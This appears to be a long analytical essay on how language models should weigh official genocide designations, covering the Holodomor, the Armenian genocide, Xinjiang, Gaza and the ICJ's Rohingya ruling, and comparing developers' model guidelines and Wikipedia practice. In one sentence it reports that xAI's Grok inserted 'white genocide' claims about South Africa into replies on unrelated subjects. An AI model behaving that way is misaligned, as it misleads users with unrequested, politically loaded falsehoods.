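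R. W. Davies and Stephen Wheatcroft, the best-known critics of the genocide thesis, studied Soviet grain records. They blame the famine on rushed industrialisation and two bad harvests, in 1931 and 1932, and found "no evidence" of a programme of genocide against Ukraine. Wheatcroft regards the government's conduct as criminal, but compares it to manslaughter and fraud. The American historian Mark Tauger argues that the 1932 harvest was 30 to 40 percent smaller than the official figure. Davies and Wheatcroft criticised his methods, but later corrected an error in their own estimate and settled on a harvest somewhat larger than his. The size of the harvest matters because a smaller one would explain more of the starvation without a deliberate policy. The Bundestag took a side in this dispute when it declared that bad harvests did not cause the mass starvation.

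Terry Martin, a historian of Soviet nationality policy, stands between the two camps. He rejects the claim that the famine was an intentional genocide of Ukrainians, and stresses that officials also terrorised Russian peasants in the grain regions of the Volga and the North Caucasus. But he considers it equally false that nationality played no part. Soviet leaders blamed Ukrainian nationalists for resistance to grain collection, and their fear of those nationalists made the repression in Ukraine worse.

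The death rates make it hard to argue that Ukrainians suffered only because they lived in grain-growing regions. They don't settle the question of intent, because a government could single out Ukrainians to break their resistance without aiming to destroy them. Famine also killed an estimated two million people in Kazakhstan, which complicates the argument further. Supporters of the genocide thesis can reply that Stalin may have had different aims in Ukraine and Kazakhstan, or that he committed genocide in both.

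Part of the disagreement is about what "destroy" means. Latysh summarises the Ukrainian historian Stanislav Kulchytsky's view that Moscow attacked Ukrainians as carriers of the idea of statehood, and wanted to stop a nation from forming without killing all its members. A sceptic could answer that this describes suppressing a political movement, which the Convention doesn't cover, while a supporter could reply that starving millions of a nation's peasants destroys part of the nation, whatever the further aim. Conquest himself, interviewed in 2006, called the famine a definite attack on the Ukrainian people but doubted that "genocide" was a very useful word for it.

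Given this record, a model could reasonably lean towards either conclusion if it explained why. The 17 recognitions after the invasion are a poor reason to lean, because the parliaments added no evidence to what historians were already debating.

### The Armenian genocide and the cost of offending Turkey

Politics sped up recognition in the Holodomor votes, but in the United States it delayed recognition of the Armenian genocide for decades. From 1915 the Ottoman Empire deported and massacred its Armenian population, killing over a million people by the Bundestag's count. Most historians outside Turkey and Azerbaijan have long accepted that this was genocide. President Ronald Reagan used the word in a 1981 statement, but Congress repeatedly declined to adopt it.

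In October 2007, the House Foreign Affairs Committee voted 27 to 21 to approve a resolution recognizing the Armenian genocide. President George W. Bush warned that it would greatly harm relations with a NATO ally, and the Turkish government was spending more than $300,000 a month on lobbyists and communications advisers. Several co-sponsors withdrew their support, and the resolution's backers dropped it before the end of the month. The argument in Washington was mostly about Turkey's help with the war in Iraq. The columnist Charles Krauthammer wrote that the genocide had "unequivocally" happened and that the House should "unequivocally" not say so at that moment.

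The House finally voted for recognition on 29 October 2019, by 405 to 11, about three weeks after Turkey attacked the United States' Kurdish partners in Syria. The Senate followed unanimously in December. Donald Trump's State Department replied that the administration's position had not changed. President Joe Biden called the killings genocide on 24 April 2021. Relations with Turkey were already strained by then, according to *US sees genocides against Uyghurs and Armenians but consistency elusive*, a news report from that spring. It also quoted the genocide scholar James Waller, who predicted that US designations would remain case by case and "informed by political decisions". In 2025 and 2026, with Trump back in office, the White House's annual statements again left out the word "genocide".

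A model that based its answers about 1915 on the White House's position would have had to change them in 2021 and again in 2025, although the archival evidence had not changed significantly. This is good evidence that politics can determine when a state uses the word "genocide". But a political motive for using the word is not a reason to doubt the claim. Members of Congress may well have been angry with Turkey in October 2019, but the Ottoman government's crimes were as well documented then as they had been in 2007. A model that called the genocide "disputed" because of that anger would mislead its user about the history.

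By common counts, 34 countries had recognised the Armenian genocide by 2026, and 34 had recognised the Holodomor as genocide. Scholars largely agree that the first was a genocide but are divided about the second. A model that used the number of recognising states as a measure of certainty would give the same answer in both cases.

### The French decision and the historians' objection

In 2012, France's Constitutional Council considered the legal effect of recognising a genocide. That January, parliament had passed a bill to punish anyone who denied or grossly minimised a genocide "recognised as such by French law", with up to a year in prison and a fine of €45,000. In practice the bill concerned the Armenian genocide, which parliament had recognised by statute in 2001. Opponents in both chambers referred the bill to the Council, which can strike down laws before they take effect.

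The Conseil constitutionnel did so on 28 February, in its *Décision n° 2012-647 DC du 28 février 2012* (2012). It reasoned that a law exists to lay down rules, and that a provision that only "recognises" a genocide lays down none, so it cannot in itself have the normative force of a law. The Council then held that parliament had violated freedom of expression by punishing people for contesting crimes that parliament itself had recognised and classified.

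The ruling only partly supports the political-opinion view. The judges did not consider whether the Armenians suffered genocide, and they did not forbid parliament to express a view. A designation without normative force can still be evidence, just as a weather report binds nobody but is evidence of rain. Garibian, in *La mémoire est-elle soluble dans le droit ?*, calls the decision confused and suspects the Council of strategically avoiding the harder questions, leaving even France's law against Holocaust denial in doubt. Public Radio of Armenia's *French Constitutional Council censors the law criminalizing genocide denial* reports that the Council struck down further provisions on genocide denial in 2017, and that Armenian organisations in France protested that it had left their community exposed to Turkey's denial.

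Some French legislators wanted to go further than the Council. *Amendement n° 10* (Tardy, Vandewalle and Maurer, 2011) proposed repealing the 2001 recognition because it set the legal classification of historical facts by statute. A report for the French Sénat on the denial bill argued that France had more suitable ways to express solidarity with victims, and warned that the new offence could restrict freedom of research.

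French historians had made this objection earlier. In December 2005 nineteen historians and writers, including Pierre Nora and Pierre Vidal-Naquet, signed an appeal titled *Liberté pour l'histoire* ("Freedom for History"). They argued that in a free state neither parliament nor the courts should define historical truth, and they asked for the repeal of parts of four laws, including the one on the Armenian genocide. Their concern was who should decide such questions, and Vidal-Naquet, for one, had long accepted that the Armenians were victims of genocide.

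The objection is strongest when a state attaches penalties to its version of history. If scholars risk prosecution for disagreeing, their published agreement is less informative. Russia has applied penalties in the opposite direction. Since 2011 its authorities have classed some books on the Holodomor as extremist, and Latysh describes a court in occupied Crimea fining the head of a library system for keeping a brochure on the subject. Because language models learn from published text, such laws could skew how their answers represent the balance of opinion. This is an inference, and no known study measures the effect.

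A resolution without penalties does much less harm because it leaves historians free to disagree. The Bundestag called for more research in its Holodomor motion. Its research service still treats such motions as non-binding expressions of political will, and adds that a parliament's assessment cannot replace historical research.

### The British rule and its critics

British governments have long held that a competent court should decide whether an event was genocide. According to the research service, this policy is meant to make the judgement harder to attack as political. The government kept to it in May 2023, when the House of Commons recognised the Holodomor as a genocide. The British rule is appealing for a language model, which could ignore every designation and report only what the courts have found.

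But many cases, including Xinjiang, may never reach a court with jurisdiction. The obstacles are greater for the Holodomor, because the Convention came into force in 1951 and does not apply retroactively, and the leaders responsible died long ago. A model that strictly followed the British rule would also have no answer on the Armenian genocide, although the historical evidence for it is stronger than in many cases that judges have heard.

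The rule also suits governments that prefer not to act. In January 2021 ministers opposed a House of Lords amendment that would have let the High Court decide whether a trading partner had committed genocide, and the Commons rejected it by 319 votes to 308. Critics could fairly ask which court the government had in mind, if not its own. They also point out that waiting for a judgment defeats the purpose of prevention. The ICJ held in 2007, in Bosnia's case against Serbia, that a state's duty to prevent genocide begins when it learns of a serious risk, which is normally years before any verdict.

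Even a court's finding is sometimes weak evidence. In January 2010, a day after opening its hearings, the Kyiv Court of Appeal found that Stalin and six other Soviet leaders had committed genocide in Ukraine, then closed the case because all of them were dead. With no living defendant to contest the charge, the proceedings tested the evidence far less than the ICJ's did in the Myanmar case.

The Dutch government adopted a broader standard in its 2017 coalition agreement, promising to be guided by court rulings, UN findings and "unambiguous conclusions from scientific research". That standard suits a model better than the British one, because it allows a firm answer on the Armenian genocide without a court ruling and supports a more hesitant one on the Holodomor. The Dutch government applied it cautiously. In February 2018 the lower house recognised the Armenian genocide with only three members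 against, but ministers still declined to take a position.

### How much a political motive proves

The most common reply to the political-opinion view is that a claim can be true whatever the motives of the people who make it. The Armenian case shows this, but a careful defender of the view can accept it. The defender claims only that the vote is uninformative, which is true if members would have voted the same way whatever the evidence.

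That is a strong condition, and it probably doesn't hold completely. A wish to help Ukraine explains why parliaments acted in 2022, but it doesn't fully explain why they chose the famine of 1932–33. Soviet Ukraine also suffered a severe famine in 1946–47, and parliaments did not hold a similar wave of votes to call that one genocide. Legislators seem to want a claim that serious scholars defend. A recognition is therefore somewhat connected to the evidence, but someone who had already read Graziosi, Martin and Wheatcroft would learn almost nothing more from it about Stalin's intent.

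Parliaments are also selective about which crimes they recognise as genocide. The Bundestag's research service found no official statement by the parliaments of Belgium, Britain, France, Italy, the Netherlands, Portugal or Spain that describes crimes in their own colonies as genocide. But Canada's House of Commons voted in 2022 to recognise the country's residential schools for Indigenous children as genocide, and the German government accepted in 2021 that its colonial forces had committed what would now be called genocide in Namibia. Germany promised €1.1 billion in aid but explicitly avoided calling it reparations. A model that relied on recognitions would have much more evidence about the crimes of rivals and vanished empires than about those of the recognising states.

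Some parliaments do investigate first. Congress paid for the commission whose research Mace directed. It reported in 1988, but both chambers passed resolutions recognising the genocide only in 2018. Belgium's parliament appointed experts in 2020 to study the country's rule in Congo, Rwanda and Burundi. They reported the following year, but two draft resolutions based on their work lapsed in 2024 because members could not agree on possible reparations. In both countries the legislature paid for serious research, but what it did with the findings depended on politics. A model can cite that research directly, as it can the Darfur survey.

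The Bundestag's recognition of the Yazidi genocide in January 2023 was more reliable than its Holodomor vote because it had better legal support. Germany's highest criminal court had just confirmed an Islamic State fighter's conviction for genocide, and members of the Bundestag referred directly to the Genocide Convention's definition.

A model that follows this approach would leave the votes out of its reasoning when asked whether the Holodomor was genocide. It might answer that Stalin's government caused mass starvation and treated Ukraine more harshly than most other regions, but that historians disagree about whether he intended to destroy Ukrainians as a group. It might also identify the evidence it rates as most persuasive. It would answer yes for the Armenian genocide and would not present Turkey's denial as a reason for doubt.

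A model that gives less weight to genocide designations because they are political has to treat official denials the same way. In April 2008 Russia's lower house, the State Duma, declared that the famine had none of the internationally established signs of genocide and should not be a subject of political speculation. Its members had at least as much political interest in the answer as the Bundestag's members did when they voted in 2022. If a model dismisses the Bundestag's vote as politics but cites the Duma's as evidence of a genuine dispute, its answer favors Russia's position, even if it was intended to be neutral.

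## The case for reporting a designation as a diplomatic position

On 21 March 2022 the US Secretary of State declared that members of Myanmar's military had committed genocide against the Rohingya. That sentence is true whatever one thinks of the label, and would still be true if the ICJ had ruled in Myanmar's favour. A model can write it without estimating how often the State Department is right or guessing why the Secretary spoke when he did.

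United States courts make a similar distinction. A witness generally can't repeat what someone said outside court to prove that it was true, but can repeat it to prove that the person said it. In a slander case, a witness may testify that the defendant called the plaintiff a thief, because the case depends on whether the defendant said it. Likewise, when a model reports a designation as a diplomatic position, it uses the designation only as evidence that a government made the statement.

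Users often want to know what position a government or parliament has taken. Someone who asks why relations between Washington and Beijing were so bad in 2021 needs to know about Pompeo's declaration, and whether he was right hardly matters to the answer. Similarly, a student writing about Ukraine's diplomacy needs the dates of the Holodomor votes.

Attributing a designation to the body that made it also suits a product with users on every side of a dispute. Readers in Moscow and Kyiv who may never agree about the Holodomor can still agree that the Bundestag voted on 30 November 2022 to recognise it as genocide, and they can decide for themselves how much weight to give that vote. If a model instead counts the US position toward an overall verdict of "probably genocide", a user who distrusts the US government can't tell how much that position affected the verdict.

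These are good reasons to use attribution when the question is about governments, but weaker ones when it is about an atrocity. The rules that AI developers publish for contested subjects partly support attribution and partly weigh against it.

### What developers' rules imply

The Model Spec is a public document describing how OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, wants its models to behave. In the version of 27 October 2025, OpenAI (2025) tells models to answer factual questions with "evidence-based information from reliable sources". When a topic has several perspectives, models should describe the significant ones and "allocate attention proportionately to their level of acceptance and evidential support".

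This section of OpenAI's guidance doesn't mention government designations. A foreign ministry is the best possible source for its own government's position, but OpenAI doesn't specify whether it is a reliable source for what happened in another country. OpenAI also doesn't specify whether acceptance by governments or by historians counts, although the choice would change how a model treats the Holodomor.

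OpenAI also sorts questions into types. Models should answer factual questions from the evidence, but generally shouldn't take a stance on moral ones, such as whether euthanasia should be legal. "Was it genocide?" doesn't fit neatly into either type. The number of deaths and the perpetrators' intent are factual questions, but the meaning of "destroy" is a matter of legal interpretation. The section uses genocide as an example only for the moral question of whether it can be justified, which a model should answer with a clear no.

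One of OpenAI's rules favours attribution, since it says models should avoid subjective terms on sensitive topics unless they are quoting or citing a specific source. If "genocide" is a subjective term, a model may write that Blinken called the killings genocide but shouldn't call them that itself. However, the word has a legal definition, and it is hard to call it subjective once a court has applied that definition to the facts.

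Other rules weigh against only reporting who holds which position. OpenAI warns against "false neutrality" where no valid opposing view exists, and treats refusal to discuss a polarising event as a kind of agenda. In its approved answer to a question about Tiananmen Square, the model calls the events of 1989 a massacre in its own words and adds that China censors discussion of them. OpenAI rejects an answer that praises the square's cultural history and omits the killings. By analogy, a model that answered a question about the Armenians with only the positions of the Turkish and US governments would be evading it, although OpenAI doesn't discuss that case.

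OpenAI reorganised the Model Spec around five values on 29 October 2026. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reports that, under the new version, a model can take a side when a user asks it to and should otherwise approach questions objectively. It isn't obvious whether "Is China committing genocide?" is a request to take a side or a factual question that calls for an objective answer.

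Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) adds that users may explicitly request a particular perspective, but the model shouldn't infer one from what it thinks they want to hear. The reason, which OpenAI had already given in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026), is that a change in factual stance stays visible if the user has to ask for it openly. So a user who writes "the Uyghur genocide" should get the same account of Xinjiang as one who writes "the so-called genocide".

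None of the changes Constantin describes concerns official designations. OpenAI explains in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that models need good judgement for situations their instructions don't address, and handling these designations is one of them. Examples of hard cases would help, but the commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, complains that many of the new examples have answers too obvious to teach a model much. He considers the new version close to the old one in both philosophy and practice. OpenAI also describes the document as a target and admits that its models don't yet fully meet it, so the rules are weak evidence of what ChatGPT will write.

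In the constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026, Anthropic asks Claude to give balanced information on contested political questions, to prefer neutral terms to loaded ones, and generally not to volunteer opinions on divisive subjects. Claude may also decline to give an opinion when a user asks for one. Anthropic limits this reticence mainly to questions on which informed people disagree because their values differ or the evidence is ambiguous, and it wants Claude to answer plainly where the evidence is clear.

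The passage on even-handedness doesn't mention official designations either. Following it, Claude would probably describe the Armenian genocide as a fact and report the disagreement over the Holodomor. Anthropic compares Claude's position to that of a judge, a mediator or a civil servant, but the three would handle a designation differently from one another, because a judge has to reach a verdict, a mediator avoids one, and a civil servant usually follows the government's line.

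Elon Musk's company xAI began publishing the standing instructions for its chatbot, Grok, in May 2025, after Grok had inserted claims about "white genocide" in South Africa into replies on unrelated subjects. In the July 2025 version, the company told Grok to look for sources representing all parties when a question was controversial, and to assume that subjective viewpoints in the media were biased. On Xinjiang, Grok would therefore look for Beijing's denial as well as Washington's accusation. But xAI gave no similar warning about bias in government statements. If Grok followed the instructions literally, it would assume that a newspaper's conclusion about genocide was biased, but not the State Department's, although the newspaper is more likely to have published its evidence.

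### Wikipedia's practice and the dispute over Gaza

Wikipedia's editors face the same choice of wording and have argued about it for much longer. Under Wikipedia's neutrality policy, they should attribute a seriously contested claim to those who hold it instead of stating it as fact in Wikipedia's own voice. They also shouldn't present an uncontested fact as somebody's opinion. Editors weigh viewpoints by their prominence in reliable published sources, whatever the general public believes. This answers the question OpenAI leaves open about whose acceptance counts.

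The encyclopedia's style guide recommends plain verbs such as "said" and "wrote", because "claimed" can hint at doubt and "revealed" implies that the statement is true. By the same reasoning, "declared" would be better than the State Department's "determined".

Wikipedia's article on Gaza shows how hard its neutrality policy is to apply. In July 2024 editors changed the article's title from one that began with "Allegations of genocide" to "Gaza genocide". By autumn 2025, its opening sentence described the genocide as a fact. Jimmy Wales, Wikipedia's co-founder, objected on the article's discussion page that November. He proposed an opening saying that governments, non-governmental organisations and legal bodies had either described Israel's actions as genocide or rejected that description.

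Many editors disagreed with him. A UN commission of inquiry and the International Association of Genocide Scholars had both recently concluded that Israel was committing genocide. The editors argued that setting governments' denials beside the conclusions of people who had studied the evidence would be a false balance.

Wales had a reasonable point about certainty, since Israel firmly rejects the accusation and the ICJ still hasn't decided the case South Africa brought over Gaza in December 2023. But his proposed sentence treats a foreign ministry and a commission of inquiry as the same kind of source, and readers would learn only that various bodies disagree. Editors could have met his objection and told readers more by attributing the conclusion to the commission and the scholars who examined the evidence, reporting Israel's denial, and noting the pending case.

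Wikipedia's policy against original research gives editors a reason to attribute claims, because they can report only other people's conclusions. Developers impose no such rule on language models, and users often ask models for a conclusion. But Wikipedia's wording also gets far more scrutiny, because each disputed sentence has footnotes, an edit history and a public page where people argue about it. A model writes each answer anew, so two users who ask the same question may get different wording without knowing it.

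### How attribution goes wrong

A model can mislead users by listing governments' positions in place of an answer, even if every sentence is true and properly attributed. A user who asks whether Israel has committed genocide in Gaza might learn that Ireland, Spain and South Africa say it has, that the United States and Germany say it hasn't, and that Britain and France are leaving the question to the courts. Adding another fifty countries would make the list more complete, but the user still wouldn't learn who died, how, or what the people responsible intended.

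Readers of a long list may also count the entries, as though governments were voting on the facts. But many of the entries aren't independent. In August 2025 Qatar issued a joint statement by 31 Arab and Islamic countries that condemned Israeli "genocide", and a reader could count that one text as 31 recognitions. Other positions are hard to score. Finland's foreign minister conceded in May 2025 that Israel's actions couldn't be anything other than genocide, but her government left the official judgement to the ICJ. A model would be wrong to score such governments as "no", because they haven't rejected the accusation.

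Even a formal vote may be about procedure rather than the alleged abuses. In October 2022 the UN Human Rights Council voted 19 to 17, with 11 abstentions, against debating a UN report on Xinjiang. A model that cited this result as an international verdict on the treatment of the Uyghurs would be misreporting it.

Which governments an answer names can matter more than how many it names. An answer on Gaza might name only the United States, Germany and Italy, which have rejected the accusation of genocide, and Britain, France, Canada and Australia, which are waiting for the courts. A reader would conclude that hardly any government has made the accusation. If the answer named Brazil, Indonesia, Turkey and South Africa instead, the accusation would look almost universal.

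On Xinjiang, naming only Western governments has the reverse effect. The United States and the parliaments of Canada, the Netherlands and Lithuania have called China's conduct genocide, while many governments in Africa, Asia and the Middle East have defended China at the UN. A model trained mostly on English text may by default cite the governments that English-language newspapers cover most. This is an inference from how models learn, and no known study tests it for genocide designations.

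A model can also make a divided country look united by leaving out abstentions. Canada's House of Commons voted 266 to 0 in February 2021 to recognise a genocide of the Uyghurs, but Prime Minister Justin Trudeau and almost all of his cabinet stayed away, and the foreign minister abstained on the government's behalf. The statement "Canada says it is genocide" therefore misstates the government's position at the time. OpenAI lists omitting certain viewpoints among the ways a model might improperly steer a user, which would seem to include leaving out abstentions or denials.

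When a model includes a denial, it should also give the reasons for it. CNN's *Myanmar genocide case can go ahead, top UN court rules* (2022) reports that Myanmar dismissed the findings of UN investigators as "biased and flawed", and said its crackdown was aimed at Rohingya rebels who had carried out attacks. The second statement is more useful because a reader can compare it with evidence about who the soldiers killed, which a bare "Myanmar denies this" would not allow.

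Finally, an answer should date the position it reports, because governments can change their positions. Gustavo Petro, as president of Colombia, accused Israel of genocide at the UN in September 2025. A year later, his successor's government notified the ICJ that Colombia was withdrawing from South Africa's case. "Colombia considers it genocide" is therefore out of date, but an answer can still accurately say that Colombia's president called it genocide in September 2025.

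### The Rohingya answer before and after 19 November 2026

An attributed sentence with a date stays true, but the answer containing it can still become outdated. A model can search the web for events after its training text ends, but this helps only if it checks how old the pages are. CNN's report from July 2022 describes the Rohingya case as about to enter a stage that would take years. A model that found the report today and copied its present tense would tell users that the case was still open.

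The table shows how an answer to the question "Did the Rohingya suffer genocide?" should have changed when the ICJ ruled.

| Written on 18 November 2026 | Rewritten after the ruling |
|---|---|
| In 2017 a military campaign by Myanmar drove about 730,000 Rohingya into Bangladesh. | No change |
| A UN fact-finding mission concluded that the campaign had included "genocidal acts". | No change |
| On 21 March 2022 the US Secretary of State declared that members of Myanmar's military had committed genocide. | No change, but it should come after the court's finding |
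| Myanmar denies genocide and says it was fighting Rohingya rebels. | Myanmar argued in court that it was fighting Rohingya rebels, and the ICJ rejected that defence. |
| The Gambia has brought a case against Myanmar at the ICJ, which has not yet ruled. | On 19 November 2026 the ICJ ruled, by nine votes to six, that Myanmar had committed genocide against the Rohingya in northern Rakhine State. |
| No international court has found that the Rohingya suffered genocide. | Delete |
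| It was probably genocide, though nobody has yet tested the evidence of intent in a full trial. | Yes. The ICJ tested the evidence of intent and found genocide, although six judges dissented. |

The first three sentences are still reliable because each reports a completed event. The others are not, because they describe something that was still going on or hadn't happened yet. Myanmar may well still deny genocide, but a model should check for a recent statement before writing "denies."

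The sentence about the US declaration shows both the strength and the weakness of attribution. It is still true, but the declaration is now background, whereas before the ruling it was among the most important official statements a model could cite. A model that still led with it would be accurate but would give the user a poor picture of what is known.

The new sentences also need care because accounts of the ruling differ on dates. Hanson's *World Court Finds Myanmar Violated Genocide Convention* (2026) quotes the court's summary, which places the genocide in northern Rakhine State during the "clearance operations" of 2017. Human Rights Watch's *World Court Finds Myanmar Committed Rohingya Genocide* (2026) dates the operations to 2016–2017. A model should follow the court's wording when accounts differ like this. Some parts of the answer will need another revision later, because what Myanmar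 must pay is still to be settled, according to The Rio Times' *World Court Rules Myanmar Committed Genocide* (2026).

Answers about other conflicts mostly don't need rewriting after the ICJ's finding of genocide in Myanmar. Outlook India's *Rohingya Genocide Verdict* explains that the judgment binds only The Gambia and Myanmar, though its reasoning may influence the pending cases over Gaza and Ukraine. A model would be misusing the ruling if it became more confident about genocide in Gaza simply because of the finding on Myanmar.

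A model that can't search could instead write that the ICJ had not ruled as of the model's latest information but may have done so since. If that information includes the January 2026 hearings, the warning should be prominent, because a judgment was likely to follow within a year or so. In August 2026, according to its *Model Release Notes*, OpenAI added a section to the Model Spec called "Be clear about capabilities and limits", and such a warning fits that heading.

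### Does attribution evade the question?

A model can attribute a genocide designation to the government or parliament that made it, then discuss the underlying evidence and give its own judgement. If the answer consists only of official positions, a user who asked whether people suffered genocide can fairly complain that they deserve more than a summary of foreign policy.

An answer about whether China is committing genocide in Xinjiang could begin with China's official statistics, which show that the region's birth rate fell by about half between 2017 and 2019, and with the evidence that officials expanded sterilisation and detained Uyghurs on a huge scale in those years. It could then explain that preventing births counts as genocide only if officials intended to destroy the group, and give a conclusion, for example that the evidence of severe persecution is strong and the evidence of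 genocidal intent is less conclusive. It should also name evidence that would change that conclusion, such as internal documents on the purpose of the birth policy. The US declaration of January 2021 and China's denial would fit in one dated sentence at the end.

Such an answer is no longer neutral, and developers differ on whether a model should give one. OpenAI now allows a model to take a side on request, while Anthropic lets Claude decline to share its view. But Anthropic's reasons for reticence fit abortion better than genocide. People often disagree about abortion because their values differ, whereas most people who disagree about Xinjiang already think genocide is wrong and dispute what Chinese officials did and intended. Where the evidence on those points is ambiguous, a model can describe the ambiguity instead of just listing governments' positions.

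A defender of pure attribution might reply that a model's judgement could be wrong, and that a mistaken verdict on genocide, repeated to millions of users, would do more harm than an incomplete answer. This is a serious reason for caution, especially about recent events. But the incomplete answer would reach just as many users, and many of them would treat the US or Chinese government's position as the verdict. If a model gives its own judgement with its reasons and degree of confidence, users can at least see where it might be mistaken.

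## Whether designations agree with later courts and inquiries

Courts and official inquiries have since examined most of the events that US Secretaries of State have called genocide, so their findings allow a rough check on Van Schaack's claim that past determinations were all warranted. Nearly all of the findings confirm that mass atrocities took place, but fewer confirm that they were genocide. For Bosnia and Sudan, the clearest finding concerns crimes committed after the US statement.

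### The record so far

| US determination | Object | Later finding | Match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bosnia, 1993 | "Acts of genocide" by Serb forces | The ICJ (2007) found genocide only at Srebrenica in July 1995 | Partial |
| Rwanda, 1994 | Killing of the Tutsi | The UN tribunal for Rwanda convicted organisers of genocide from 1998 onwards | Full |
| Iraq, 1995 | Killing of Kurds in 1988 | An Iraqi court convicted the campaign's commander of genocide in 2007 | Full, but the trial had flaws |
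| Darfur, 2004 | Sudan's government and the Janjaweed | A UN commission (2005) found no government policy of genocide; a court (2010) ordered the president's arrest for genocide, but has not tried him | Disputed |
| ISIS, 2016 | Yazidis, Christians and Shia Muslims | A UN inquiry (2016) and German courts (from 2021) found genocide of the Yazidis | Full for Yazidis, untested for the others |
| Xinjiang, 2021 | China, for crimes against Uyghurs and other minorities | The UN human rights office (2022) found possible crimes against humanity; no court has heard the case | Untested |
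| Rohingya, 2022 | Members of Myanmar's military | The ICJ (2026) held Myanmar responsible for genocide | Full |
| Sudan, 2025 | Members of the RSF and allied militias | A UN mission (2026) found hallmarks of genocide in the capture of El Fasher in October 2025 | Partial |

The 1993 US statement on Bosnia agrees less with the ICJ's later ruling than it may appear to. US officials could only have meant the early part of the war, when Serb forces killed, detained and expelled Bosnian Muslims across much of the country. The ICJ later examined those crimes and did not find conclusive proof of genocidal intent. It found genocide only at Srebrenica, where Bosnian Serb forces murdered about 8,000 Muslim men and boys two years after the US statement. Akin notes that the court could not attribute the Srebrenica killings to the Serbian state, and instead held Serbia responsible for failing to prevent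 the genocide and to cooperate in punishing it.

Criminal courts disagreed about the earlier crimes. The UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia convicted the Bosnian Serb leaders Radovan Karadžić and Ratko Mladić of genocide at Srebrenica but acquitted them of genocide in other towns in 1992. German courts convicted Nikola Jorgić, a Bosnian Serb paramilitary leader, of genocide for crimes around the town of Doboj in 1992, because they held that destroying a group as a social unit could be enough. Whether the US statement was correct at the time therefore depends partly on what "destroy" means. It was a good warning in any case, since Bosnian Serb forces later committed genocide at Srebrenica.

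The Iraqi verdict is weak support by itself, because the government removed the presiding judge partway through the trial. But a Dutch court had already concluded in 2005 that Iraq's Kurds suffered genocide, while trying a businessman who had sold Saddam Hussein's government ingredients for chemical weapons. The later findings on ISIS are narrower than Kerry's determination. UN investigators reported in June 2016 that ISIS was committing genocide against the Yazidis, but noted that it accepted the existence of Christians who paid a tax. No court is known to have convicted an ISIS member of genocide against Christians or Shia Muslims.

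For Darfur, the answer has changed with the standard of proof. The UN commission reported in January 2005, four months after Powell's determination, that Sudan's government had not pursued a policy of genocide, though some individuals might have acted with genocidal intent. In 2009 judges at the International Criminal Court (ICC), which tries individuals, left genocide out of an arrest warrant for President Omar al-Bashir because the prosecutor's evidence allowed other reasonable conclusions. The appeal judges ruled that having to exclude every other reasonable conclusion was too strict a test for a warrant, and in 2010 the court issued a second warrant that included genocide, although the prosecutor's case was essentially the same. Bashir has never stood trial at the ICC, so a model can't accurately describe Powell's determination as confirmed or refuted.

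### How the ICJ ruled on the Rohingya

Blinken's March 2022 determination has faced the most demanding test of any recent designation. The ICJ heard both sides and, unlike in the Srebrenica case, had no earlier convictions to rely on. Adnan argued in *From Fact-finding To Fact-proving At The ICJ*, a commentary on the January 2026 hearings, that the court's standards were "structurally designed" to make genocide findings rare.

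The judges found that Myanmar's forces had killed Rohingya, caused serious bodily and mental harm, and imposed measures to prevent births. The majority asked what else could explain this conduct to decide whether the forces had acted with genocidal intent.

The court accepted that Rohingya insurgents had carried out the attacks Myanmar pointed to, but fighting insurgents didn't explain why soldiers had killed babies, committed rape on a large scale and methodically burned villages. The court's president, Yuji Iwasawa, said such acts "are not consistent with an intent to conduct counterinsurgency operations", according to WGCU's *The U.N.'s top court rules Myanmar committed genocide against the Rohingya* (2026), an NPR report. The majority also considered how the military had driven people out. *Myanmar Genocide Ruling Challenges Israel’s Defence of Its War in Gaza* (2026) explains that attacks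 on people already fleeing helped establish an intent to destroy the group. An army that only wants people to leave has little reason to shoot them on the road. The judges also thought the scale and methods of the violence went beyond collective punishment, the Mail & Guardian reports.

According to Akin, the court considered the 2017 operations alongside long-standing discrimination, earlier military operations and the resettlement of Rohingya land by others. Aceris Law adds that the judges found the military had run a coordinated Facebook network promoting hostility towards the Rohingya. Because Myanmar controlled much of the evidence and had not cooperated, the court allowed itself to draw inferences more freely about matters that only Myanmar could know, but it left the burden of proof on The Gambia.

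The six dissenting judges objected to this method because, in their view, the majority had accumulated background material without excluding other reasonable explanations, such as expulsion or collective punishment. Sands writes in *Can a Country Be Guilty of Genocide?* that the dissenters thought Myanmar might have committed human rights violations and war crimes, but not genocide. He was counsel for The Gambia and had reason to welcome the result, but he describes the dissents as sharp.

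Academic lawyers are also divided over whether the court made genocide easier to prove. The Canadian scholar Mark Kersten says the standard did not change. Yuval Shany of the Hebrew University agrees that the formal standard is the same, but told Weiss (2026), in *‘Completely incoherent’*, that considering a wider range of evidence together makes it easier to meet. If Shany is right, the court's earlier approach might have produced no finding of genocide from the same evidence about the same events in Rakhine State, and Blinken's determination would appear in the table as a failure.

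The majority found insufficient evidence for The Gambia's argument that restrictions on food, movement and medical care could have killed a substantial part of the group over time. It also rejected The Gambia's claim that Myanmar had directly and publicly incited private individuals to commit genocide. These rejections make the main finding more credible because they suggest that the judges tested each allegation separately.

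### The weight the court gave to American material

According to Aceris Law, the court gave no weight to third parties' legal conclusions, so the US determination probably had no direct influence on the verdict. The court relied on evidence from UN investigators, witnesses, satellite images and documents. It could in principle also have given weight to facts that American investigators had collected from refugees, but summaries of the judgment emphasise the UN material.

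The judges did not simply defer to the State Department, so their ruling is useful as a check on its conclusion. But the two conclusions aren't fully independent. US investigators and the UN mission both interviewed refugees in Bangladesh about the same attacks, so an error common to those accounts could have affected both. A shared error about the basic facts is unlikely given the amount of physical evidence, including hundreds of burned villages, but a shared error about intent is harder to rule out.

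### Washington's response to a ruling it had anticipated

The judgment agreed with the US government, but the State Department did not welcome it. On the day of the ruling, the department told NPR that it was studying the decision and that the proper interpretation of the Genocide Convention was "of paramount importance, as is preventing politicization of the ICJ". In October, before the ruling, the US ambassador to the UN, Mike Waltz, had warned that the court must not lower the threshold for proving genocide, because others could use a lower one against American and allied soldiers.

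The Contrarian, a US opinion site, calls the reaction inconsistent with the 2022 determination. The department told the site that it had provided more than $2.5 billion in aid for Rohingya refugees since 2017 and was still concerned about abuses against them. The published reply did not include Blinken's word "genocide".

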